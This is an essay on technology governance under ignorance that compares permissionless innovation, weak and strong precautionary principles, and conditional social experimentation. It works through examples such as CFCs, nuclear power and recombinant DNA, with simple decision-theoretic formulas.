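The critics of unearned confidence say that it is wrong to release a technology whose large-scale effects nobody can foresee. Advocates of open experimentation reply that a restriction is open to the same complaint:

1. Restricting a technology across a whole society is itself a large-scale intervention. It changes what people use instead, what firms invest in and what anyone later invents.
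2. Nobody can foresee all of these effects.
3. If unforeseeable large-scale effects were enough to condemn an action, they would condemn the restriction as well as the release.
4. Ignorance alone therefore gives no reason to prefer restriction.

Several writers have made parts of this argument. In a letter, Wildavsky quotes the economist Herbert Simon as saying that "inaction is also action". Thierer quotes the law professor Frank Cross as saying that efforts to remove one risk will create new ones. Kevin Kelly writes on his blog, The Technium, that in a fast-changing world, keeping the status quo may do harm that becomes visible only with time. A ban on CFCs in the 1930s, for example, would have kept older, more dangerous refrigerants in use, and nobody could have predicted the other effects.

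The objection defeats arguments from ignorance alone, but it favors neither side, so it does not show that a society should go ahead. Advocates often support going ahead by pointing to the record of progress. Econlib (2007), for example, says that people today can see how lucky they are by looking back at the year 1000 or across at poorer countries. This is evidence that technology has done far more good than harm so far. It is weaker evidence about ruinous technologies, because only survivors can look back. The same selection effect weakened the safety case for the particle collider.

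Several differences between releasing and restricting a technology could break the tie. One is whether people can undo the decision. Nobody can collect a gas that has spread through the atmosphere. A parliament can lift a ban, but in practice old rules tend to survive. Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated, though some may have needed no updating. Lifting a ban also can't undo the harm it has already done, such as the deaths of people who needed a forbidden medicine.

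Releasing a technology may also have a worse worst case than restricting it. Restriction mostly leaves people with dangers they already know, whereas release may expose them to a danger no one has faced before. This favours restriction unless the status quo is itself heading for disaster, as when the new technology is the only defence against an epidemic.

People cannot learn much about a technology that nobody uses, which is a reason to release it. They still need to monitor its effects and compare them with what happens without it. A ban in one country can provide that comparison if another country permits the technology. A worldwide ban or a worldwide release would leave nothing to compare, and More (2006) worries that global regulation would impose the most restrictive policy on everyone.

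### When trial and error works

Hayek and Wildavsky rely on people noticing a failure, surviving it and doing something else. That is likely to happen only under certain conditions:

1. The error is visible, so that people know they have something to correct.
2. It is local, so that most people escape the damage and can act on the lesson.
3. It is reversible, at least in the sense that those affected can recover and change course.
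4. Errors are independent of one another, so that one mistaken idea does not make every trial fail at once.
5. The people who make the error bear its cost, which gives them a reason to avoid it and to stop.

A failed restaurant meets all five conditions. The owner sees the empty tables within weeks. Diners go elsewhere, the restaurant closes, and someone else takes over the building. Other restaurants have different cooks and menus. If each of ten restaurants independently has an even chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If they all shared one menu and so succeeded or failed together, it would be one in two. The owner bears most of the loss. Staff and lenders lose something too, but they agreed to work for the business or lend to it. Nobody had to know beforehand what the neighbourhood wanted to eat. Food poisoning does not meet all five conditions,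 because diners cannot see the danger and they are the ones who fall ill.

CFCs, a persistent pollutant, meet none of the conditions. A leaking refrigerator gave no sign of damage to the upper atmosphere. The gases spread around the world and stayed in the air long after their release. Manufacturers had settled on the same few compounds, so competition between them could lower the cost of production without testing whether the compounds were safe. Nearly all of the damage fell on people other than the makers.

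Most technologies lie between these cases, and entrenchment can move them towards the second as they spread. Wildavsky's wish to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate makes sense because, once a society depends on a single source of energy, a fault in that source is no longer local or independent of other faults.

Open experimentation has a serious difficulty with large-scale effects. A thousand small trials may all go well and reveal nothing about these effects, and a trial wide enough to show them is no longer local. Trial and error is therefore weakest at revealing the effects in dispute here, though it remains a very good way to find out whether a product works and whether people want it.

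### Liability instead of approval

Advocates argue that when a maker's errors harm other people, courts can make the maker pay, which restores the fifth condition without anyone having to ask permission. The 2022 essay from the Technology Liberation Front lists lawsuits for harm, class actions, product recalls and consumer protection as remedies, and argues that acting after the fact is generally better for innovation than prior restraint. *The Proactionary Principle* makes a similar case for the common law, under which people are liable for injuries they cause.

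This suits Hayek's argument well. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use whatever it knows about its own product, including things a regulator would never learn. It can also go ahead at once if it judges the danger small.

The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* its size, *A* the company's assets and *t* the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and prove it. Society's expected loss is *pH*, but the company's expected payment is only

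*p* × *t* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*)

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets considers a product that has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion. The company can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to pay $10 million even if victims can always trace the harm to it. A profit of $20 million would make the release worthwhile for the company. If victims have only a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, the expected payment falls to $1 million.

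Tracing the harm from CFCs to a particular company would have been almost hopeless. Molecules of a given compound are the same whoever made them, and nobody can say which ones led to a particular person's skin cancer. The harm also comes many years after the release, by which time a company may have closed and its owners may have spent the profits.

In More's account, the common law makes liability proportionate to foreseeable risk, so a maker would owe little or nothing for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A legislature could extend liability to unforeseen harm, which would give victims a claim and companies more reason to look for hidden dangers. But companies still could not take specific precautions against a danger that nobody has imagined.

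Full liability can also discourage useful products. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create. If a product brought society $1 billion of benefits and $50 million of harm, its maker would earn about $20 million and owe $50 million, so it would not release the product, even though society would gain a net $950 million. Perhaps for such reasons, advocates of open experimentation do not consistently support liability. Thierer's blueprint, for example, would protect online intermediaries, such as platforms that carry other people's content, from "punishing liability".

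Governments can fix some of this by requiring companies to carry insurance or deposit money before a release. But a company that must satisfy an insurer or a regulator before it starts no longer has the freedom that permissionless innovation is meant to provide.

### Does anyone defend the unconstrained version?

Hayek, Wildavsky, Max More and Thierer all accept some government action or some restrictions on technology. Hayek wanted governments to act through known general rules. *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), a summary published by the IEA, a London think tank, notes that he was willing for them to provide a broad range of social services. Wildavsky would have prevented the most dangerous harms and limited a technology that became too dominant. Max More permits proportionate restrictions. Thierer accepts controls on some technologies before anyone has used them, and the recalls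 he favours are close to a stopping rule imposed from outside.

Andreessen comes closest to opposing all restrictions on technology, since he attacks precaution and risk management without naming any technology that a government should restrict. But he does not call for abolishing courts or the general law, and his silence on exceptions is weak evidence that he would refuse them all. He does not say whether he would let anyone who wished experiment with dangerous pathogens.

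Advocates of open experimentation defend a strong presumption in favour of trying, with exceptions for catastrophe. Their opponents also allow most new products to go on sale without special proof. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much evidence of a possible catastrophe should reverse the presumption, and the advocates mostly ask for more than anyone can have when a technology's large-scale effects cannot be foreseen.

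## The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action against serious possible harm before anyone has proved that harm. Thierer and Max More would instead restrict a technology only after someone has shown that serious harm is probable. Defenders of precaution think this is too late, because people may have good reason to suspect a harm long before they can say how probable it is, and the technology may be entrenched by the time they can.

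The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives several motives for precautionary rules. One is that decision-makers have often ignored early warnings and so allowed avoidable damage. Another is moral concern for the environment, human health and future generations. Philosophers have also defended precaution as the rational way to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and most of the theoretical dispute is about that defence.

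### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. A government may still decline to act because the measures cost too much or the threat seems minor. Anyone who wants a restriction still bears the burden of proof and must point to a threat, but they no longer have to prove it fully before a government acts.

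In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a strong form of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, reported their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible. If an activity raises such a threat, people should take precautions, and the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that victims then have to prove what injured them.

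*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) distinguishes the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to avoid precautions, from the strong form, under which uncertainty is a reason to take them.

When Molina and Rowland published their prediction about CFCs in 1974, nobody had measured any damage to the ozone layer. A government that accepted the Rio principle could not have used the lack of measurements to justify waiting, though it could have weighed the cost of each action. Under the Wingspread rule, the manufacturers would have had to show that their gases were harmless, which they could not have done. Neither rule would have helped in 1935, because nobody could have identified a threat.

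Few people object to the weak form. Buchak lists three common criticisms of the strong form: it lacks a good justification, it is vague, and it considers only one kind of worst case, even though every policy carries some risk. Its modern defenders have mostly responded by narrowing it.

### Jonas on good and bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known moral argument for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that modern technology affects the future much further ahead than anyone can predict. For a large enough project, people can usually produce both a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one, but can't tell which is right. Jonas argued that the gloomy forecast should take priority when human survival is at stake.

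Jonas argues that people who heed a false warning lose an improvement, whereas people who ignore a true one may lose everything, including the chance to learn from the mistake. This is his reason for heeding the gloomy forecast, and he does not claim that the forecast is more likely to be true. Evolution can make many errors without disaster because it proceeds by small steps, but technology takes large steps quickly and then becomes hard to stop or redirect, much as Collingridge described. Jonas also holds that individuals may gamble with what belongs to them, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity.

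Jonas made an exception for desperate situations, in which a statesman may risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction. He did not think the same risk was justified to make a tolerable life better, which he believed was the purpose of most new technology.

The Texas Observer essay needed this argument when it advised people to assume the worst about the replacements for CFCs. But Jonas's rule covers only threats to human survival or to what makes life human, so it doesn't justify expecting the worst of every new refrigerant. It also gives no clear answer when each side can describe how the other's choice might lead to extinction. For example, if a new technology might be the only defence against a deadly epidemic, its supporters can appeal to Jonas too.

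### The best worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state more exactly when such caution is rational. His core precautionary principle (2006) uses a rule called maximin, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. As a general rule this would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road for pleasure. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and applies maximin only when all of them hold:

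1. Decision-makers don't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. They care little about any gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they cannot accept.

Suppose a new food preservative would be worth 100 units to a society if it is safe, but minus 1,000 if it poisons the soil. The old preservative is worth 90 in either case. If nobody knows how likely the poisoning is, the extra 10 units are a poor reason to risk the soil, so it is sensible to follow maximin and keep the old product. Now suppose the old one is worth only 5, because much of the harvest rots and people go hungry. The gain above the minimum then matters a great deal, so the second condition fails and Gardiner's principle does not apply.

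Spray cans in 1974 fit the conditions well. Scientists disputed the probability of serious ozone loss, the loss would have been intolerable, and people could use other deodorants. Stich (1978) complains in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that legislators meanwhile worried about the deodorant industry's profits. Refrigeration was a harder case, because people depend on cold storage for food and medicine. In 1935 the principle would have given no reason to oppose CFCs, since the old refrigerants were dangerous and the possible damage from CFCs was unknown.

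*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula can capture what people mean by precaution, and offers several practices from navigation as better models. Gardiner's conditions do leave much to judgement, particularly which outcomes are unacceptable. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar treat that question as political, to be settled by what contemporary societies wish to avoid. They therefore do not rest the principle on a moral theory.

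Buchak offers a less absolute alternative, in which people give worse outcomes extra weight but still count the better ones. In her example, someone chooses between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.1, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.99, and failure at either is worth nothing. The ordinary expected values are 1 for music and 0.99 for law. A cautious person might weight each success by the square of its probability, which lowers music to 0.1 and law only to 0.98. Law is then far better, although the probabilities and the value of each career haven't changed. The same person would still choose music if success in it were valuable enough.

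Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. Buchak argues that when policymakers choose for others without knowing how cautious those people are, they should give the worse outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. Future people cannot state their preferences, so she concludes that governments should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. The same reasoning applies to any technology that affects people who were never asked. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)* also argues that an aversion to risk supports precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does.

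Her method still needs at least rough probabilities and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be. It suits risk, and perhaps some cases of uncertainty, but it cannot weigh an outcome that nobody has thought of.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong form but confine it to ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot win it back, because he can no longer play. If each trial carries a probability *q* of ruin, and the trials are independent, the probability of surviving *n* of them is

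(1 − *q*)^*n*

A society that accepts a 1% chance of ruin 100 times has only a 37% chance of surviving, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. With a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving falls to 37% after 10,000 trials. Taleb and colleagues argue against taking such a risk even "just once", because whatever makes the first trial reasonable will make the next one reasonable too.

They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails here. They measure harm as people's total loss over time, so a permanent loss is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. In the break-even rule, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), an infinite *H* lowers the threshold to zero. Any real chance of ruin, however small, then justifies a restriction, and the innovator must prove safety.

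The argument also shows why ignorance might favour caution even though it hides benefits as well as harms. Suppose the best estimate puts a project's outcome four units above the point at which ruin begins. If errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 30,000. If people trust the estimate less and double the standard deviation, the chance of ruin rises to about 1 in 44. The chance of a wonderful outcome rises as well, but a society that no longer exists cannot benefit from it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, not less.

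To decide which technologies belong in this category, they ask whether harm would stay local or spread through a connected system, and whether a single event could outweigh all the others combined. They think analysts can often tell whether a harm would spread without knowing what the harm is, so their test can apply to at least some cases of ignorance. It might have flagged CFCs in 1935 because they are stable, but it would also have flagged every other stable gas, including harmless ones.

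Taleb and colleagues do not apply their rule to small-scale nuclear power, because its dangers are well studied and mostly local. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly. Critics have objected to this application more than to the mathematics. The Parrott Lab, a university plant-science group, says Taleb and colleagues ignore biological constraints on how a modified gene could endanger the world's food supply. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, calls the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and biologically naive. Biologists would have to determine whether a particular crop could ruin the world, because a theorem about gamblers cannot show this.

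Repeated trials make ruin certain only if the risk per trial doesn't shrink fast enough. If a society starts with a 1% risk and halves it every time, its chance of surviving forever is about 98%. It could also accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk no more than a hundred times, which would keep the total risk just under 1%. Learning and restraint can therefore make some dangerous trials survivable, but a society can't rely on learning from disasters if the first one would destroy it.

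The assumption that ruin is an infinite loss is harder to defend. If every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion risk is as bad as an even chance, and people cannot choose between two options that both carry some risk. Humanity will presumably not last forever, so its loss would be immense but finite. The threshold for acceptable risk is then tiny instead of zero, and the decision depends on how likely ruin is.

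### Is a possible catastrophe enough?

In the 1970s some opponents of recombinant DNA research argued that an altered bacterium might prove deadly and that people would have no defence against it. They said that nobody could prove the probability was zero, and that the loss would be so enormous that no research could be worth the risk. The philosopher Stich calls this the "doomsday scenario" argument. He accepts its premise but argues that the conclusion also requires the principle that people should ban anything that might lead to such a catastrophe.

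This principle would end almost all research. The next compound chemists make might be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in pollination might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain. Stich also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because even a small chance of hell is too terrible to risk. The wager fails because there could also be a jealous rival god who damns only Christians. Similarly, stopping the research might itself cause a disaster. If the climate changed, people might starve because the ban had kept anyone from learning how to alter crops quickly.

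Taleb and colleagues come close to the principle that Stich rejects when they write that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They answer the objection that this would paralyse people by pointing out that a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not endanger humanity. That answer covers everyday risks, but not Stich's weed, which would spread. They would probably reply that farmers have cross-bred plants for thousands of years without disaster. They put great weight on such records, and note that life on Earth has survived some three billion years of natural variation. But the selection effect that weakened the collider's safety case also weakens this evidence.

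Other defenders require a catastrophe to be plausible before anyone takes precautions against it. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster explains that this condition goes by several names. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Gardiner limits his principle to "realistic outcomes". The condition answers Stich's objection about bare possibility, but it excludes dangers nobody has thought of yet, since nobody can judge them plausible.

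Stich himself suggests a better principle for the cautious side, which is that people should stop an activity unless they know "with considerable assurance" that the probability of disaster is very low. He thinks this principle is worth taking seriously, but notes that it ignores benefits.

Stich also shows how researchers could provide such assurance. For an altered bacterium to cause an epidemic, scientists must make a dangerous strain, and it must escape, survive in nature, and compete successfully with microbes that natural selection has shaped. The probability of an epidemic is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If tests show that the chance of escape is at most one in a thousand and the chance of survival after escape is at most one in a hundred, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the other two steps are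 certain. This method works for dangers that people can describe, but Stich concedes that no data would help much in estimating the probability of harms that nobody has thought of yet.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American law professor Cass Sunstein makes the broader charge that the strong form of the principle forbids releasing a technology, banning it, or doing anything in between, because each option creates some risk of harm. For example, a government that delays a medicine to protect patients from its side effects leaves other patients to die of the disease. This is the symmetry objection applied to a particular rule. Sunstein thinks people miss the problem because they notice losses more than forgone gains and assume that nature is benign, so they consider only some of the risks.

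Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, gave the most direct reply in 2015. He asks decision-makers to settle how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it they need, before they apply the principle. They then judge the proposed precaution by the same two standards and reject it if the principle would forbid it. Steel calls this test consistency. If several precautions pass, a second test, efficiency, favours the least costly. He calls the two tests together proportionality.

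A ban on CFC spray cans passes the consistency test, because nobody had comparable evidence that doing without them would cause a catastrophe. An immediate ban on all refrigeration would fail, since spoiled food and medicine would plausibly do grave harm. Sunstein's objection holds against a principle that counts every risk on any evidence, but under Steel's version most risks of acting or not acting are too minor or too poorly supported to count. When both options carry well-supported risks of the same gravity, the principle favors neither, and people have to decide on other grounds. Steel's tests also leave open how grave the harm and how strong the evidence must be, so somebody who wants a particular answer can set those standards to get it.

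Taleb and colleagues reply to Sunstein differently. They say their argument relies only on how long nature has lasted, not on a belief that it is benign. When a system is at risk of ruin, they recommend removing the source of the danger rather than adding an intervention to counter it, since the intervention may carry hidden dangers of its own. This advice supports withdrawing a new chemical, but it is less helpful against a natural epidemic, where people may have to add something, such as a vaccine.

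Another reply to Sunstein might be that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Stich agrees that this is often so. A man has no strong duty to spend $5,000 on a neighbour's gambling debt to save him from being shot, but he may not shoot the neighbour to save his own $5,000 car. These judgements depend on a normal course of events, in which the man neither pays nor shoots. There was no agreed normal course for recombinant DNA research. If people expect the research to go on, a ban harms the patients it would have cured. If they expect no research, a ban takes nothing from those patients, and the research harms anyone it injures. The argument depends on a default, so it cannot be used to show which default is right.

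### Is the principle coherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a precautionary rule conflicts with ordinary requirements of rational choice. His target is the principle as a decision rule, which Carter and Peterson describe as one that states when rationality requires action. His first result shows that no ranking of actions can satisfy all of the following conditions:

1. **Precaution.** If two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the one less likely to do so is better.
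2. **Dominance.** If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not better.
3. **Trade-offs.** If an action becomes less likely to bring the better of two non-fatal outcomes, some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
4. **Ordering.** The ranking covers every pair of actions and never runs in a circle.

The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose plan A offers a comfortable life and a two-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and plan B offers a slightly less comfortable life. Under the trade-off condition, there is some lower risk for B, perhaps one in a million, that makes it exactly as good as A. But the precaution condition implies that B is then better than A, because its risk is lower, so the two conditions cannot both be true.

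Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough. He added that some values cannot be compared exactly, so no reduction in risk would precisely offset a loss of comfort. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) answers both points by extending Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values cannot be compared.

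Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection, that Peterson has misdescribed the principle, looks stronger. Peterson's first condition puts even the smallest reduction in fatal risk ahead of any amount of ordinary welfare. Few defenders ask for that. Rio mentions cost-effective measures, Gardiner applies maximin only when the forgone gains matter little, and Buchak allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a risk. Taleb and colleagues are more vulnerable to Peterson's argument, because no benefit can outweigh an infinite loss. They could reject the trade-off condition, but they would then have to give up any amount of comfort to lower a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin by a trillionth.

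### When unknown outcomes favour the familiar option

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, show what must be true for outcomes nobody has listed to favour the safer choice. Standard decision theory assumes that the decision-maker's list of possibilities includes the true situation. They add a "none of the above" possibility and give every item on the list a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs there. These weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one.

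Suppose a new technology beats a familiar one by a total of *D* over the listed possibilities, after weighting each of them. Nobody knows what would happen in the unlisted case, but the decision-maker is willing to say that the familiar option would then be better by at least *L*. If the unlisted case has weight *μ*, the familiar option is at least as good overall when

*μL* ≥ *D*

The familiar option's smallest advantage in a surprise (*L*), multiplied by the weight given to surprises (*μ*), must be at least as large as the new technology's advantage in the cases people have foreseen (*D*). If *D* is 10 and *μ* is 0.1, then *L* must be at least 100.

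People can often give only a range for how much better the familiar option would be in a surprise. Suppose the range is 40 to 200. After weighting, it becomes 4 to 20, and *D* lies within it, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Minimax regret, a different rule, can still give an answer. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If the familiar option's largest weighted regret in any listed case is 15, this rule selects the familiar option, because the new technology's weighted regret in a surprise could reach 20. Two careful people with the same figures can thus disagree because they use different rules.

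Under the first rule, *L* must be positive if *D* is, so the decision-maker has to believe in advance that surprises will favour the familiar option. Dominitz and Manski take this idea from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose case for precaution depends on most surprises being unpleasant. Ignorance alone does not justify that belief, so somebody has to defend it with evidence, such as the fact that a substance persists, spreads or has irreversible effects. Dominitz and Manski also admit that people may find it hard to give any weight to a possibility they cannot describe.

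The familiar option may require more government action than the alternative. Dominitz and Manski suggest that in climate policy, rapid emissions cuts may be the safe choice and gradual cuts the one that risks unpleasant surprises. For refrigerants in 1935, the familiar option was the older, more dangerous gases. *D* was therefore large, and a cautious official would have needed a strong reason to think the unknown effects of CFCs would be worse.

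## The case for experimenting under conditions

Hayek and Wildavsky relied on trial and error, which works only if people can notice a mistake, survive it and change course. Supporters of conditional experimentation want somebody to make sure people can do all three before a technology spreads. They accept that nobody can foresee its large-scale effects, so they try to regulate how a society discovers them.

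### Small steps and cheap mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper applied this idea to politics. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) partly in response to the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed redesigning a whole society based on a theory of where history was heading. The encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering* explains that he expected such plans to fail because new knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict what scientists will discover.

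Popper wanted reformers to make small changes and correct them as they learned. In a passage reprinted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, he describes a reformer who "knows, like Socrates, how little he knows" and who compares the expected results with the actual ones at each step. This goes further than letting people try things, because the reformer has to say beforehand what should happen. Otherwise, people can call almost any result a success.

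Collingridge gave similar advice about technology. He thought people should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. A simple formula shows what is at stake. If a fault does harm *h* each year, people take *d* years to notice it and *c* years to replace the technology, and the replacement costs *k*, then

cost of the mistake = *h*(*d* + *c*) + *k*

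Suppose two ways of generating electricity each have a hidden fault that does 10 units of harm a year until the equipment is replaced. With small turbines, people notice the fault after two years and take another year to replace them, at a cost equivalent to 5 units of harm, so the total loss is 35 units. With a few huge power stations, people take ten years to notice and fifteen to rebuild, at a cost equivalent to 200 units, so the total loss is 450. A planner can roughly estimate the time and cost of replacement from the size, price and construction time of the equipment, without knowing what the fault will be.

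The time needed to notice a fault is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the fault. Replacing a technology also may not end the harm. Manufacturers could change the gas in a spray can fairly easily, but the CFCs already in the air stayed there. A planner who considered only the cost of changing the product would have greatly underestimated how hard the harm was to correct.

### Technology as a social experiment

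Van de Poel (2015) gives the fullest set of conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have not operated it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

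Regulators usually base their decisions either on harms that scientists can prove or on scenarios of what might go wrong. Van de Poel thinks both approaches leave people unprepared for surprises. Scenarios can also draw attention to dramatic but unlikely dangers. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-replicating robots consume everything on the planet. Eric Drexler, the engineer who described it, later agreed that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel still wants people to predict what they can, but he expects some effects to appear only once a technology is in use. He therefore asks when it is acceptable to expose people to those effects.

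Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had already argued in an engineering ethics textbook that people must give informed consent to such experiments, as patients do in a medical trial. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for many technologies. Developers often cannot identify everyone at risk, and even if they could, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information people would need may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf, but they did not say whether its decision had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would bring back the veto, and it is doubtful whether a majority vote would still count as informed consent.

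Van de Poel therefore went back to the moral principles behind consent. Medical ethicists commonly use four: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. He examined articles from three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the United States' Common Rule). He could match nearly all of them to one or more of these principles, except for some explanatory passages and two articles that assigned responsibility to particular people.

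He then adapted the rules to technology. Some needed little change, such as the duty to stop a harmful trial. Others assumed things that are missing outside medicine. For example, the codes require qualified experimenters, but when a technology enters society there is no single experimenter, so van de Poel asks instead for a clear division of responsibilities. He ended up with sixteen conditions, which fall into four groups:

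| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Containing harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the trial; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not weaken society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, changes and stops the trial |
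| Consent | Inform the people exposed; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let those people influence the trial; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection, or make sure that they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

The condition on scale comes from Popper, the one on flexibility from Collingridge, and the one on resilience from Wildavsky. Wildavsky argued for resilience as an alternative to trying to prevent every danger, but here it limits which trials a society should allow.

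Medical codes require the benefits of a trial to outweigh its risks. Van de Poel drops this rule because nobody can calculate the balance when some effects are unknown, and he asks only that people have reason to expect some benefit. A product with a trivial benefit could pass that test while posing a grave danger, so protection against such products depends mainly on the conditions for containing harm.

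Van de Poel also says that each condition holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and that people should revise the list as they gain experience. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog essay on his framework, asks whether some conditions are essential to any legitimate trial and whether others can give way to social progress. Van de Poel leaves this to public debate. A developer who wants to skip a condition can therefore always claim to have a good reason, so someone else needs the authority to reject that claim.

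### How nuclear power measures up

Nuclear reactors do well on several of the conditions for containing harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes their safety record to redundant protection against failure and to the small number of plants, most of them run by competent organisations. Having few plants makes it easier to monitor them and to spread the lessons of an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public received so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl, the site of the 1986 accident, had a dangerous design, poorly trained operators and a bad emergency response. About 35 people died soon after the accident, and the projection is about 4,000 later deaths from cancer.

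The evacuation around the Fukushima plant in 2011 helped keep projected radiation deaths among the public close to zero, but the disruption killed about fifty people who were ill or elderly. A measure that helps a trial meet one condition, containing harm, can therefore cause it to fail another, protecting the most vulnerable.

Nuclear power does worse on flexibility, since large plants become entrenched. People who live nearby can withdraw only by moving away. The conditions are hardest to meet for waste, because people thousands of years from now cannot approve or influence the project. A government could reasonably conclude that running reactors is an acceptable trial but that creating more waste without a place to store it is not.

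### Counting both errors

A regulator who monitors a trial still has to decide what evidence should stop it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) offers a method that draws on both principles. European industry representatives have promoted the innovation principle since 2013. Under this principle, EU institutions should assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because they amount to taking full account of the consequences of both false alarms and missed harms.

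In the notation used earlier, a technology has a probability *p* of being harmful, a missed harm costs *H*, and a false alarm costs *B*. The ratio of the two expected costs is

*R* = (1 − *p*)*B* / *pH*

Suppose regulators can order a study that gives the technology a danger score. Scores for harmless technologies follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on *D*, both with a standard deviation of 1. *D* therefore measures how well the study can tell them apart. Expected costs are lowest if regulators restrict any technology that scores above

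*x* = *D*/2 + ln(*R*)/*D*

For a fairly good study, with *D* equal to 2, the cut-off is 1 when *R* is 1, and regulators have a 16% chance of making either error. If a missed harm is so serious that *R* is one in ten thousand, the cut-off falls to −3.6. Even a harmless technology would score above that 99.98% of the time, so regulators should restrict the technology now without waiting for the study, which fits the weak precautionary principle. If *R* is ten thousand, the cut-off rises to 5.6. A harmful technology would almost never score that high, so regulators should permit it now, which fits the weak innovation principle. Between these extremes, the study's result could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

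Better evidence widens this middle range. Suppose *R* is one in ten. With the good study, a harmless technology has a 44% chance of scoring low enough for regulators to permit it, so the study is worth having. With a poor study, where *D* is 0.5, a harmless technology has almost no chance of scoring that low, and regulators may as well restrict it at once. People who trust no study in effect set *D* at zero and judge by *R* alone. If two such groups disagree about *R*, one will want a ban and the other free release, whatever scientists find.

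The strong principles cannot be combined in this way, because each in effect treats one error as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues do with ruin. Regulators who follow one of them must always restrict or always permit, whatever the evidence. Even the weak versions require a list of possible losses, so they help much more under uncertainty than under ignorance.

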